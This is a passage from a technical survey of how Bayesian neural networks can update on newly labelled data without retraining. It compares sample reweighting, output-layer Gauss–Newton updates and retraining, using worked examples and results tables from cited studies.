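Once someone has labelled an unfamiliar input, the usual way to learn from it is to retrain the network on the old and new data together. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that the real strength of a Bayesian network may be that it can skip this retraining. They argue that approximate Bayesian networks have improved only marginally on ordinary ones when judged on one prediction at a time. But a Bayesian network has a distribution over settings of its weights, so it can learn from a new label by using Bayes' rule to move probability from some settings to others, without computing a gradient. An ordinary network can't do this because it has only one setting.

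Updating by reweighting has two proposed uses. It would let large models in production, which are otherwise static, adapt as labelled data arrive. It could also avoid the retraining normally needed after every batch of labels in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next.

### From Bayes' rule to an algorithm

Suppose that $M$ networks represent the posterior, either as the members of an ensemble or as dropout samples. Each starts with a posterior weight of $1/M$. When $n$ new labelled examples arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each network's posterior weight by the probability that the network gave to each new label, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

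$$v_m = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w_j)}$$

The updated prediction for a new input is the weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

The networks never change. Each new label requires one pass through each network, and the program needs to store only one running total per network. With dropout, it must also keep the same random patterns of dropped units throughout, because a posterior weight has to belong to a fixed sub-network.

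Suppose three networks, A, B and C, start with equal weights and give every new label a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. After 10 labels the products of these probabilities are 0.349, 0.107 and 0.006, so the posterior weights are about 0.75, 0.23 and 0.01. After 32 labels, A has a weight of 0.98 and B has nearly all the rest. A common summary is the effective number of networks, $1/\sum_m v_m^2$, which equals $M$ when the posterior weights are equal and 1 when a single network has all the weight. In this example it falls from 3 to 1.6 after 10 labels and to 1.05 after 32.

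### Why the average turns back into one network

B loses to a small but steady advantage, even though it is not a bad network. The log of the ratio between two posterior weights is a sum over the new labels, so such an advantage makes the odds grow exponentially with the number of labels. If one network's average NLL is lower than another's by only 0.001, the odds in its favour after 10,000 labels are about 22,000 to 1.

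Luck can have the same effect. Suppose two networks are equally good on average, but the difference between their log probabilities varies from label to label with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 labels, the total difference has a standard deviation of 5, and a difference of that size gives odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of whichever network happened to do better.

This undoes much of the improvement in calibration from averaging. When one member has 98% of the posterior weight, the average has almost the same confidence as that member, and is usually about as overconfident.

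The effect on unfamiliar inputs can be larger. Suppose that A, B and C each give a different class a probability of 0.96 for an odd photograph, as in the earlier example with cats, dogs and horses. With equal posterior weights, the averaged probability of each class is one third, and the mutual information is 0.90 nats. After the 32 labels, the averaged probability of A's class is 0.94, and the mutual information is 0.07 nats. Judged by mutual information, the photograph now looks familiar, although none of the 32 labels were related to it.

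Under exact inference, the posterior also concentrates as data arrive, but on every function that fits, including functions nobody sampled, and many of those can still give different predictions for the photograph. Reweighting a handful of networks creates much the same situation in practice as the sceptics' artificially extreme example, in which the posterior has only two possible functions and their disagreement vanishes everywhere after a few observations.

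Reweighting can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the current posterior for some quantity is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and five samples from it are −1.2, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.2. Twenty new measurements, each with noise of standard deviation 1, average 2. The exact updated posterior has mean 1.90 and standard deviation 0.22. Reweighting puts almost all of the weight on the sample at 1.2, which is more than three standard deviations below the exact mean, and leaves practically no uncertainty.

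More samples would solve this problem in one dimension, where about 6% of draws from the old posterior lie within two standard deviations of the new mean. But if ten independent quantities all moved this far, fewer than one draw in a trillion would be that close to the new mean in all ten. A network has far more than ten weights, although many of them may hardly affect its predictions.

### Joint and marginal predictions

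A marginal prediction gives probabilities for the label of one input, while a joint prediction gives probabilities for every combination of labels on several inputs. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two models of a coin. In the first, each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. In the second, the coin has a 2/3 probability of always landing heads and a 1/3 probability of always landing tails. Both models give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, so no test of single predictions can distinguish them. But the probability of three tails in a row is 1/27 under the first model and 1/3 under the second. If the coin lands tails once, the first model still gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, while the second gives it 0.

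Joint predictions determine how a model updates, because a conditional probability is a ratio of joint ones:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{p(y, y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x, x_1, \dots, x_n)}{p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}$$

With sampled networks, the numerator and denominator are averages of products over the samples, and their ratio is the reweighting rule above. Kirsch and colleagues also write the joint NLL of a sequence as a sum:

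$$-\log p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{ labels } 1 \text{ to } i-1)$$

The joint NLL is therefore the total loss of a model that predicts each label, sees the answer and updates before the next one. The ordinary NLL scores a model that never updates. They conclude that the ordinary NLL is the right measure for a fixed model and the joint NLL is the right measure for one that keeps learning.

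Wen and colleagues prove that joint information matters even if the only goal is to make good predictions one at a time. Their theorem concerns a model that computes its new parameters $\theta_{t+1}$ from its current parameters $\theta_t$ and the latest example, without returning to the old data $\mathcal{D}_t$. If its future predictions have a total expected error of at most $\epsilon$, measured as KL divergence from the exact Bayesian predictions, then

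$$I(Y_{\text{future}}; \theta_t \mid X_{\text{future}}) \;\ge\; I(Y_{\text{future}}; \mathcal{D}_t \mid X_{\text{future}}) - \epsilon$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The current parameters must therefore retain all but $\epsilon$ nats of what the old data reveal about the future labels taken together. An approximation can give perfect probabilities today and still fail this condition, in which case its later predictions have to suffer. The theorem sets a requirement for good updating but does not supply a method that meets it.

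### Testing joint predictions

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, measured how well common methods predict several labels jointly. They generated two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs from random neural networks, so the true label probabilities were known. They trained each method on between 1 and 1,000 examples. The errors in the table are KL divergences from the true probabilities, for one label at a time and for ten labels together. Lower errors are better.

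| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Error, one label | Error, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Dropout and ordinary ensembles were hardly better than a single network, which treats the ten labels as independent. The Monte Carlo sampler, which approaches the exact posterior given enough computation, reduced the joint error by 31%. Ensembles with prior functions achieved most of that reduction with much less computation. A prior function is a fixed random network whose output is added to that of an ensemble member. During training, the member learns to compensate for it on the training data but not elsewhere,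 so the members' predictions still differ where data are scarce.

In a separate test, each method repeatedly chose among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards, learning from each result. Methods with good joint predictions lost less reward, but the quality of a method's single predictions did not correlate significantly with how much reward it lost.

These problems are small and artificial. Ensembles clearly improve ordinary calibration on photographs, but they did not here. Osband and colleagues suggest this may be because they tuned the methods for a mixture of single and joint error, or because the networks had the same architecture as the network that generated the data.

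Measuring joint predictions on realistic data takes care, because randomly drawn inputs may not reveal whether a model learns from earlier outcomes. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of 1,000 coins, each with its own unknown bias. In ten random draws with replacement, the chance of getting any coin twice is only about 4%, so a model that never learns from a toss scores almost as well as an exact Bayesian one. In logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even batches of 10,000 random inputs did not clearly separate the ideal model from one that always predicts 0.5.

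Their remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and draws the whole test batch from those two. Ten labels are then enough to tell the models apart. On real datasets tested this way, tuned methods again made similar single predictions but clearly different joint ones. Kirsch and colleagues object that dyadic sampling tests only whether a model can update on two inputs at a time. They propose comparing an updated network directly with a retrained one.

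### Updating compared with retraining

Kirsch and colleagues ran that comparison on handwritten digits with Monte Carlo dropout. The training images came either in random order or in an order chosen by an algorithm that picked the most informative images, so that 70 were enough for 90% accuracy. Starting from 20 images, they trained a network at each step and then updated it with the next five labels, either by reweighting 10,000 dropout samples or by retraining. The table shows the average change compared with ignoring the five labels.

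| Order of images | Method | Change in accuracy | Change in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively chosen | Reweighting | −5.7 points | +0.16 |
| Actively chosen | Retraining | +2.0 points | −0.062 |
| Random | Reweighting | 0.0 points | 0.00 |
| Random | Retraining | +1.8 points | −0.075 |

Retraining on the random images gained 1.8 points, so they did contain something to learn, but reweighting gained nothing from them. On the chosen images, reweighting made performance worse. Informative images are those that should change the posterior most, so the old samples are least likely to include a good answer for them. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of dimensions. They expect ensembles to have even more trouble, because a few members, however diverse, provide fewer alternatives to reweight than thousands of dropout samples.

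This was an initial experiment on one easy dataset, with one kind of approximate posterior. Huseljic and colleagues got a similar result with larger pretrained networks and a different source of samples. They fitted a Gaussian posterior to the last layer and drew 10,000 settings of its weights. For a task with 47 classes of texture, that layer had about 18,000 weights, so there were fewer samples than weights. The networks had trained on 100 examples and then received between 10 and 100 new ones. On the three datasets with the most classes, retraining steadily improved accuracy, but reweighting gave lower accuracy than not updating at all. Reweighting helped somewhat when the original training set had fewer than 50 examples.

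Huseljic and colleagues had already tried to soften the update by raising the likelihood to a power $\gamma$ below 1:

$$v_m \propto \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w_m)\right)^{\gamma}$$

In the example of A, B and C, a power of 0.1 would leave an effective number of 2.5 networks after 32 labels instead of 1.05, but the 32 labels would then count as only 3.2. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, no power that Huseljic and colleagues tried made reweighting better than not updating. They chose 0.005 for images and 0.01 for text. At 0.005, 100 new labels count for no more than half a label, and accuracy on the textures still fell.

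### Cheaper samples and a gentler rule

Other researchers have tried to provide better functions to choose from. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) add a small network, the epinet, to a large trained one. The epinet takes the large network's features and a random vector $z$ as input, and its output is added to the logits. Each value of $z$ gives a different function, so drawing a new sample requires only a pass through the epinet. Part of the epinet is a fixed random network that acts as a prior function.

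On ImageNet, a ResNet with an epinet had a much lower joint NLL than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. It also beat SNGP and dropout on joint NLL, and its predictions for single inputs were about as good as the plain ResNet's. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the advantage in joint predictions persists on shifted data. The vector $z$ had only 30 dimensions, so a good function should be easier to find by sampling $z$ than by sampling millions of weights. But a low joint NLL under dyadic sampling is indirect evidence about updating, because it measures predictions of repeated labels for two inputs, not how new labels change predictions on a whole test set.

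Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, did test updates. Their main application is reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. They attached 100 small output networks, or heads, to one pretrained model, gave each head its own prior function, and reweighted the heads with a few labels from each new task. They also replaced the likelihood with a count of mistakes:

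$$v_m \propto e^{-(\text{number of new examples that head } m \text{ gets wrong})}$$

If a head assigns a probability of 0.0001 to the label of a mislabelled example, the likelihood rule multiplies the head's posterior weight by 0.0001. The counting rule multiplies it by 0.37, however confident the head was. On one set of questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with the counting rule, but only to 62.3% with the likelihood rule. Almost all of the likelihood rule's gain came from the first label, after which it overfitted to individual heads. With the counting rule, the effective number of heads, measured using entropy, was still about 43 out of 100 after 20 labels.

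On RewardBench, a collection of such tasks, the equal-weight average of the heads was 87.1% accurate, slightly worse than the original model's 88.4%. Updating on ten labels per task raised it to 89.7%. The original model did not have those labels, so part of the gain reflects extra information. Weights chosen using the test answers would have reached 93.1%, so there were better combinations of the heads than the update found.

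People's preferences differ, so an equal-weight average can mix several reasonable readings of the training data, and a few labels can identify the right one. The sampled networks offered fewer useful alternatives for other kinds of change. When Lee and colleagues reweighted 100 separately trained networks on three shifted regression datasets, the typical error fell by 6% on one and by less than 1% on the others. Reweighting the heads brought no improvement on four of the WILDS datasets, including the wildlife photographs and satellite images. Lee and colleagues suspect that no combination of the heads matched what the new data required. On a fifth, the tissue images, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.2%, though results varied by several points between runs. Reweighting did better than fine-tuning on the tissue images with four or eight labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number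 of labels grew. Fine-tuning can learn functions that none of the heads compute.

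## Updating the output layer, and a direct comparison

An output-layer update shifts and narrows a Gaussian posterior over the last layer's weights, so it can produce functions outside the existing sample, whereas reweighting only changes how much each sampled function counts. The update leaves the hidden layers unchanged and needs neither the old data nor a second network.

Huseljic and colleagues developed such an update for active learning. In the first version of their paper, from 2022 with Marek Herde as lead author, they compared the update with reweighting and retraining. They measured predictions and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection before and after the new data arrived.

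### One step towards the new posterior

Suppose that a network with two classes turns an input into features $h$ and computes the logit $h^\top w$. A Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian posterior over $w$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. When new examples arrive, this posterior serves as the prior. Up to a constant, the log of the updated posterior is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(w-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (w-\mu) + \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid h_i, w)$$

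The second term is not quadratic in $w$, so the exact result is not Gaussian. The method finds a new Gaussian close to it by taking one Gauss–Newton step, which uses the curvature of the function as well as its slope. At the old mean the prior term has no slope, so only the new examples push the mean:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \gamma\, \Sigma' \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the network's predicted probability of class 1, $y_i$ is the true label (1 or 0), and $\gamma$ is the step size, which is 1 for a standard step. An example that the network already predicted well has almost no effect on the mean.

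$\Sigma'$ is the updated covariance. Each new example adds $p(1-p)\,hh^\top$ to the inverse covariance, just as each training example does in SNGP. Inverting the whole matrix again would be slow, but the Woodbury identity gives the effect of one added term directly:

$$\Sigma' = \Sigma - \frac{p(1-p)}{1 + p(1-p)\,v}\,(\Sigma h)(\Sigma h)^\top, \qquad v = h^\top \Sigma h$$

The algorithm applies this correction once per example, moves the mean, then recomputes the covariance using the probabilities at the new mean. With $D$ features, each correction takes roughly $D^2$ operations, regardless of how many examples the network trained on.

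In an example with two features, the output weights start with a mean of zero and the identity matrix as covariance. A new example has features (1, 0) and label 1. The network gives it a probability of 0.5, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 and the correction is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The variance along (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.8, and the mean moves by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in that direction. At the new mean, the probability is 0.60 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.24, which gives a final variance of about 0.81. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.83, so one step is a good approximation here.

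The approximation gets worse as new data move the mean further from its starting point. A Laplace approximation assumes that it is centred on the peak of the posterior, and new data move that peak. Huseljic and colleagues accept this because they add at most a few hundred examples at a time.

### Why unfamiliar inputs could stay uncertain

In the worked example, an input with features (0, 1) keeps its variance of 1 and its mean logit of 0. The update has no effect on it, because under the old posterior its logit was uncorrelated with that of the new example. For any input with features $h_*$, the variance falls by

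$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1+p(1-p)\,v}\,\big(h_*^\top \Sigma\, h\big)^2$$

Updating the output layer greatly reduces uncertainty only for inputs whose logits vary together with the new example's. Reweighting networks can reduce uncertainty for all inputs, because disagreement disappears everywhere when one network takes nearly all the weight. The output-layer update should therefore make the network more certain near the new data and leave it uncertain elsewhere, which is what OOD detection needs.

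The update also keeps the posterior Gaussian, so the confidence of two-class ReLU networks far from the data is still subject to the limit that Kristiadi and colleagues proved. However, this limit gets looser as the mean grows and the smallest variance shrinks.

These results depend on the features. The variance for an unfamiliar input with features (0.8, 0.6) would fall from 1 to 0.88, although the network has learned nothing about that input. If the hidden layers give a teapot the same features as a cat, new photographs of cats will also make the network more certain about the teapot. New labels cannot fix this, because the update never changes the hidden layers.

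*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) updates only the last layer of its Bayesian network. Each layer's posterior depends on the weights sampled for the layers before it, so new data would have to update every layer in turn, which is impossible once the original data are gone. The paper therefore treats the earlier layers as a feature selector inferred from the original data.

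### The comparison with retraining

Herde and colleagues trained networks on between 16 and 320 examples and then supplied 32 new ones. They reweighted ensembles of 20 networks and sets of 1,000 dropout samples, and they tried both kinds of update on SNGP. They used four datasets. Letter and PDigits describe characters by short lists of measurements, MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing. They repeated every experiment ten times.

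On MNIST, reweighting the ensemble worsened its negative log-likelihood (NLL) by 0.028 and lowered its AUROC for entropy-based out-of-distribution detection by 0.049. Updating SNGP's output layer improved its NLL by 0.028 and its AUROC by 0.003.

The table gives the average results for SNGP with the output-layer update. The two AUROC columns use the entropy and the variance of the prediction, respectively, as the uncertainty score.

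| Data | Stage | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Before | 54.3% | 1.929 | 0.845 | 0.833 |
| Letter | Updated | 55.8% | 1.878 | 0.852 | 0.835 |
| Letter | Retrained | 57.2% | 1.834 | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| PDigits | Before | 89.0% | 0.502 | 0.941 | 0.940 |
| PDigits | Updated | 90.3% | 0.457 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| PDigits | Retrained | 91.1% | 0.430 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
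| MNIST | Before | 88.6% | 0.423 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MNIST | Updated | 89.2% | 0.395 | 0.923 | 0.939 |
| MNIST | Retrained | 91.1% | 0.337 | 0.926 | 0.941 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Before | 68.5% | 0.924 | 0.764 | 0.863 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Updated | 69.1% | 0.890 | 0.759 | 0.863 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Retrained | 70.3% | 0.858 | 0.765 | 0.869 |

The update improved accuracy and NLL on all four datasets. It achieved about a third of retraining's gain in NLL on MNIST, a little over three fifths on PDigits, and about half on the other two. On MNIST it took 0.17 seconds, while retraining took 46. Detection improved slightly on three datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST the entropy score got worse and the variance score did not change.

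Reweighting did better with SNGP than with the ensemble. Herde and colleagues drew 20,000 settings of SNGP's output weights and reweighted those, with the following changes from the results before the update:

| Data | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | −0.6 points | −0.014 | −0.010 | +0.027 |
| PDigits | +0.8 points | −0.049 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| MNIST | +0.5 points | −0.029 | 0.000 | +0.002 |
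| Fashion-MNIST | +0.5 points | −0.030 | −0.009 | −0.010 |

On the three datasets with ten classes, reweighting improved NLL about as much as the output-layer update did. The ensemble's failure on MNIST is therefore largely due to having only 20 networks to choose from. Reweighting lowered accuracy on Letter, which has 26 classes and about 26,600 output-layer weights, compared with about 10,200 for the others. With only 1,000 samples, accuracy fell by 2.3 points and NLL worsened by 0.034.

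The output-layer update was also less sensitive than reweighting to SNGP's settings. When Herde and colleagues changed the scale of the Gaussian process's kernel from 8 to 1 on Letter, reweighting reduced accuracy by 9.9 points, while the output-layer update raised it by 1.3 points. The output-layer update did not worsen accuracy or NLL at any setting they tried. It also made predictions faster, taking 2.2 seconds for the MNIST test, compared with 5.2 seconds for reweighting with 20,000 samples.

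How the variance was computed mattered more than either update. Before any new data arrived, the variance across sampled output layers had an AUROC of 0.709 on Fashion-MNIST. The variance score had an AUROC of 0.863 in the version that predicts with the mean-field formula instead of samples.

### Better predictions, worse detection

The fall in entropy AUROC on Fashion-MNIST is probably not due to chance, although it was only 0.005 and Herde and colleagues tested only improvements for significance. The AUROC did not improve at any setting they tried, and it fell further when they repeated the Gauss–Newton step. The table shows changes from the results before the update.

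| Steps | NLL, Letter | AUROC by entropy, Letter | NLL, Fashion-MNIST | AUROC by entropy, Fashion-MNIST | AUROC by variance, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.051 | +0.007 | −0.034 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| 2 | −0.085 | +0.013 | −0.045 | −0.010 | −0.002 |
| 5 | −0.136 | +0.022 | −0.045 | −0.020 | −0.009 |
| Retraining | −0.095 | +0.015 | −0.066 | +0.001 | +0.006 |

On Letter, more steps improved both NLL and detection. On Fashion-MNIST, the second step improved NLL but the next three did not, and detection by entropy worsened throughout. Retraining improved NLL more than any number of steps did and did not harm detection, so learning from the new clothing images does not by itself make unfamiliar images harder to detect. One possible reason for the difference is that an output-layer update keeps the features fixed. If some unfamiliar images share features with the new examples,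 the update will raise confidence on both, whereas retraining can learn features that separate them. The experiment does not test this explanation.

On Letter, five steps also improved NLL more than retraining did, which is odd because the steps are meant to approximate retraining. Retraining may have stopped short of the best fit, or the repeated steps may have counted the new examples more than once. Double counting could happen if the program simply repeated the formula above, which leaves out the prior's pull back towards the old mean. That pull is zero at the first step, which starts from the old mean, but not at later steps.

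Neither version of the paper reports expected calibration error (ECE), so it is unclear how much updating improved calibration. Accuracy rose in every case in the main table, and this rise may explain some or all of the improvement in NLL.

The networks were also small, and most had been trained on few examples. In early trials with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Herde and colleagues found no significant improvement from updating, possibly because a network trained from scratch on few photographs has poor features, which retraining can improve but an update cannot.

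### Pretrained networks

The later version of the paper avoids this problem by using networks that already have good features. For images, Huseljic and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, which gives the output layer 384 features. For text, they used BERT, which gives it 768. They tested the update on three image and three text datasets, each with 10 to 150 classes.

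With 10 new examples, the update improved accuracy on every dataset, whether the network had started with few examples or many. With 100 initial examples and between 10 and 100 new ones, it beat both reweighting and a plain gradient step on the three datasets with the most classes. The plain step moves the mean along $\sum_i (y_i - p_i)h_i$ without multiplying by the covariance, so it scales all directions equally. It worked when the initial training set had fewer than 50 examples but sometimes lowered accuracy with larger sets. The covariance is therefore useful for the update even if the uncertainty estimates are not used, because it allows large changes only in directions that the old data constrained weakly.

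After training on 1,000 examples, the plain gradient step was about 1,700 times faster than retraining, and the full update was nearly as fast. The hardware favored retraining, which ran on a graphics card while the updates ran on an ordinary processor.

Updating is fast enough to test many candidate batches in active learning. In one experiment, Huseljic and colleagues drew 2,000 random batches, updated the network on each, and chose the batch that raised accuracy most. Retraining on each batch would have taken far too long. This approach beat every practical selection method they tested, but they present it as an upper limit because it needs labels that a real user would not have yet.

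Huseljic and colleagues measure quality only by accuracy in this version. One of their text datasets, CLINC, includes requests of unknown types, but they do not report using these to measure out-of-distribution detection before and after each update.

Another method lets the whole network respond to new data but still has trouble with images. *Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning* (Scannell, Mereu and colleagues, 2024) approximates a trained network by a function linear in all its weights. This approximation is equivalent to a Gaussian process, which the method summarises at a small number of inducing points. Each new example then adds a term to each of two running sums. On three small regression datasets, the NLL was 0.50, 0.16 and 0.15 after updating, close to the 0.47, 0.13 and 0.14 after retraining. On the first dataset, updating took 0.04 seconds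 and retraining took 18 seconds.

Updating did not improve predictions in initial experiments on images. Scannell and colleagues suspect that the covariance function, which comes from the trained network's gradients, is inaccurate away from the training data. They also note that the linear approximation becomes outdated as new data arrive, since it describes the network only near its old weights. They ran their OOD tests on the networks before any update.

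### What a step size of 10 means

Huseljic and colleagues chose the step size $\gamma$ by trying several values on two datasets, with 50 initial examples and up to 10 new ones. A step size of 1, the value from the derivation, improved accuracy but left it well below that of retraining. A step size of 10 brought accuracy close to that of retraining, and 30 was too large for CIFAR-10. They used 10 in all later experiments.

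In the worked example, a step size of 10 moves the mean to 4 instead of 0.4, and a single label raises the probability at the mean from 0.5 to 0.98. An exact calculation would need about 220 copies of that label to put the peak of the posterior at 4. Yet the variance along (1, 0) falls only to 0.98, compared with 0.81 after an ordinary step, because $p(1-p)$ is only 0.018 at a probability of 0.98. No number of copies of the label would produce both results, since the mean corresponds to hundreds of labels and the covariance to less than one.

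The step of 10 also weakens the limit on confidence far from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues' formula puts that limit at 0.67 after the ordinary step and 0.998 after the step of 10.

This example overstates the effect in a trained network because its identity covariance lets the mean move freely. When earlier data have already made the variance small, a step of 10 has nearly the same effect as counting each new label ten times.

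The large step size can also be read more favourably, as a correction for an approximation in the covariance. With more than two classes, Huseljic and colleagues simplify the covariance by treating the labels as numbers with Gaussian noise, so each example adds $hh^\top$ to the inverse covariance instead of $p(1-p)\,hh^\top$. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, and is 0.09 at a probability of 0.9, the simplified covariance is at least four times too small in directions with plenty of data, and ordinary steps are too short by the same factor. A step size of 10 would roughly restore the right length for examples with a probability near 0.9. The mean may then end up close to where Bayes' rule would put it, but the covariance and the uncertainty computed from it are still too small.

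Either way, someone who wants calibrated probabilities should not choose the step size by accuracy alone, because accuracy does not penalise a step that makes every prediction too confident.

### An update with measured calibration

*Online Bayesian Node Classification on Inductive Graphs under Distribution Shift* (Xu, Mateos Buckstein and Lu, 2026) applies a similar update to graphs, such as networks of papers that cite each other, and does report ECE. A graph neural network computes features for each paper from its content and its neighbours. After training, the method freezes this network and updates only a Gaussian over the output weights as labels for new papers arrive.

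Their step size $\eta$ multiplies the new examples' contribution to both the mean and the inverse covariance. For one update with no other changes, this amounts to counting each label $\eta$ times. In the worked example with $\eta = 10$, the variance along (1, 0) becomes 1/(1 + 10 × 0.25) = 0.29 and the mean becomes 1.43, compared with an exact posterior peak of 1.63 for ten copies of the label. The mean and covariance therefore reflect roughly the same amount of evidence, unlike when the step size affects only the mean.

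Xu and colleagues also discount old evidence and add a penalty that keeps the weights near their trained values. Both changes matter mainly over long sequences. They predicted each batch before using its labels and averaged the results over the sequence. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are small networks of university web pages. Cora and ogbn-arxiv are citation networks, and the test papers in ogbn-arxiv were published after the training papers.

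| Data | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, updated | NLL, fixed | NLL, updated | ECE, fixed | ECE, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.4% | 81.9% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Cornell | 67.1% | 69.0% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Texas | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Wisconsin | 75.6% | 78.0% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 50.5% | 54.3% | 2.16 | 1.64 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

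The ECE values for the web pages carry almost no information, because each batch had only about 7 to 11 pages. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions at a confidence of 0.7, and these are split into five bins of two, its expected ECE is 0.29. Chance alone could therefore produce scores between 0.21 and 0.29.

The result on ogbn-arxiv, with about 486 papers per batch, is more convincing. Xu and colleagues compared 12 methods, of which the fixed model had the worst ECE, and updating lowered it to about the level of temperature scaling, at 0.10. Updating thus corrected a serious miscalibration under distribution shift. But they did not retrain a network on the old and new papers together, so the loss in quality from not retraining is unknown.

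The improvement is also little evidence about the posterior's spread, because all three measures use the probabilities at the posterior mean. In the study's algorithm, the covariance only controls how far each weight moves. A well-calibrated mean is useful in practice, but it does not show whether the updated covariance would give good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs. The study did not test OOD detection.

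### Detection with frozen and moving features

The closest recent evidence on detection comes from an output layer that learns entirely through Bayesian updates. In *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026) replace the softmax with a probit model, which uses the cumulative curve of a normal distribution. The posterior from each batch becomes the prior for the next. Within each batch, the program approaches the peak of the new posterior by repeating a closed-form calculation, which requires no step size. Between batches, it adds a little variance to keep the covariance from vanishing over a long sequence.

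They trained this layer on frozen features from DINOv3-Huge, a large pretrained vision transformer. They compared it with an ordinary output layer with temperature scaling and with a variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL), which fits a Gaussian over the output weights by gradient descent. The table shows the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true-positive rate, using maximum softmax probability as the score.

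| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary layer | VBLL | Updated layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The updated layer was the best at detecting unfamiliar images on all three pairs. On CIFAR-100, however, it had the worst NLL of the three methods (0.203, compared with 0.188 for the ordinary layer and 0.193 for VBLL), despite slightly higher accuracy. Its probabilities on familiar images were therefore probably less well calibrated.

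These results show that Bayesian updates on good fixed features can produce a strong detector. The experiments did not test how new labels affect an existing detector, because all three layers were trained on the same data from the start, with repeated passes over it.

Marković and colleagues also trained the whole network on ImageNet, so the features changed along with the output layer. They tracked how well confidence separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The AUROC for this separation peaked partway through training, then fell by 0.073 for the updated layer, 0.059 for the ordinary layer and 0.028 for VBLL. Meanwhile, accuracy and NLL held steady or improved.

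The ordinary layer has no posterior covariance, so a shrinking covariance cannot explain the fall there. Marković and colleagues attribute it to a closer fit to ImageNet, which also raises confidence on the renditions. Since the renditions belong to known classes, some of that extra confidence may be justified.

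## What many updates in a row do

Most experiments on updating add one small batch of examples from the same source as the old data. A network in use may go through hundreds of updates, and the later data may include new classes or come from new sources. Small errors can then accumulate, and the network can lose what it learned first.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network only on new data changes any weights that help reduce the loss on that data, including weights that the old classes depend on. Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, trained an ordinary network on five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair at a time. The final network was 19.9% accurate over all ten digits, about what it would score if it knew only the last pair. Training on all the digits together gave 93.0%. The sequentially trained network had an ECE of 0.703, which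 implies that its average confidence was about 0.9 even though most of its answers were wrong.

A network can still forget what it learned earlier when each round of training starts from the old weights, but freezing the weights stops it from learning anything new. Researchers in continual learning look for a compromise between retaining old knowledge and learning from new data.

The difficulty depends on what the network must predict. In task-incremental tests, the test specifies which pair a digit belongs to, so the network only has to choose between two answers. In class-incremental tests, it must choose among all the digits seen so far. Domain-incremental tests use the same answers throughout, such as "even" and "odd", while the inputs change.

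### How approximation errors compound

Exact updating gives the same posterior as retraining on all the data, but practical methods have to replace each new posterior with a simpler distribution before going on:

$$q_t(w) = \text{proj}\big(q_{t-1}(w)\; p(\mathcal{D}_t \mid w)\big)$$

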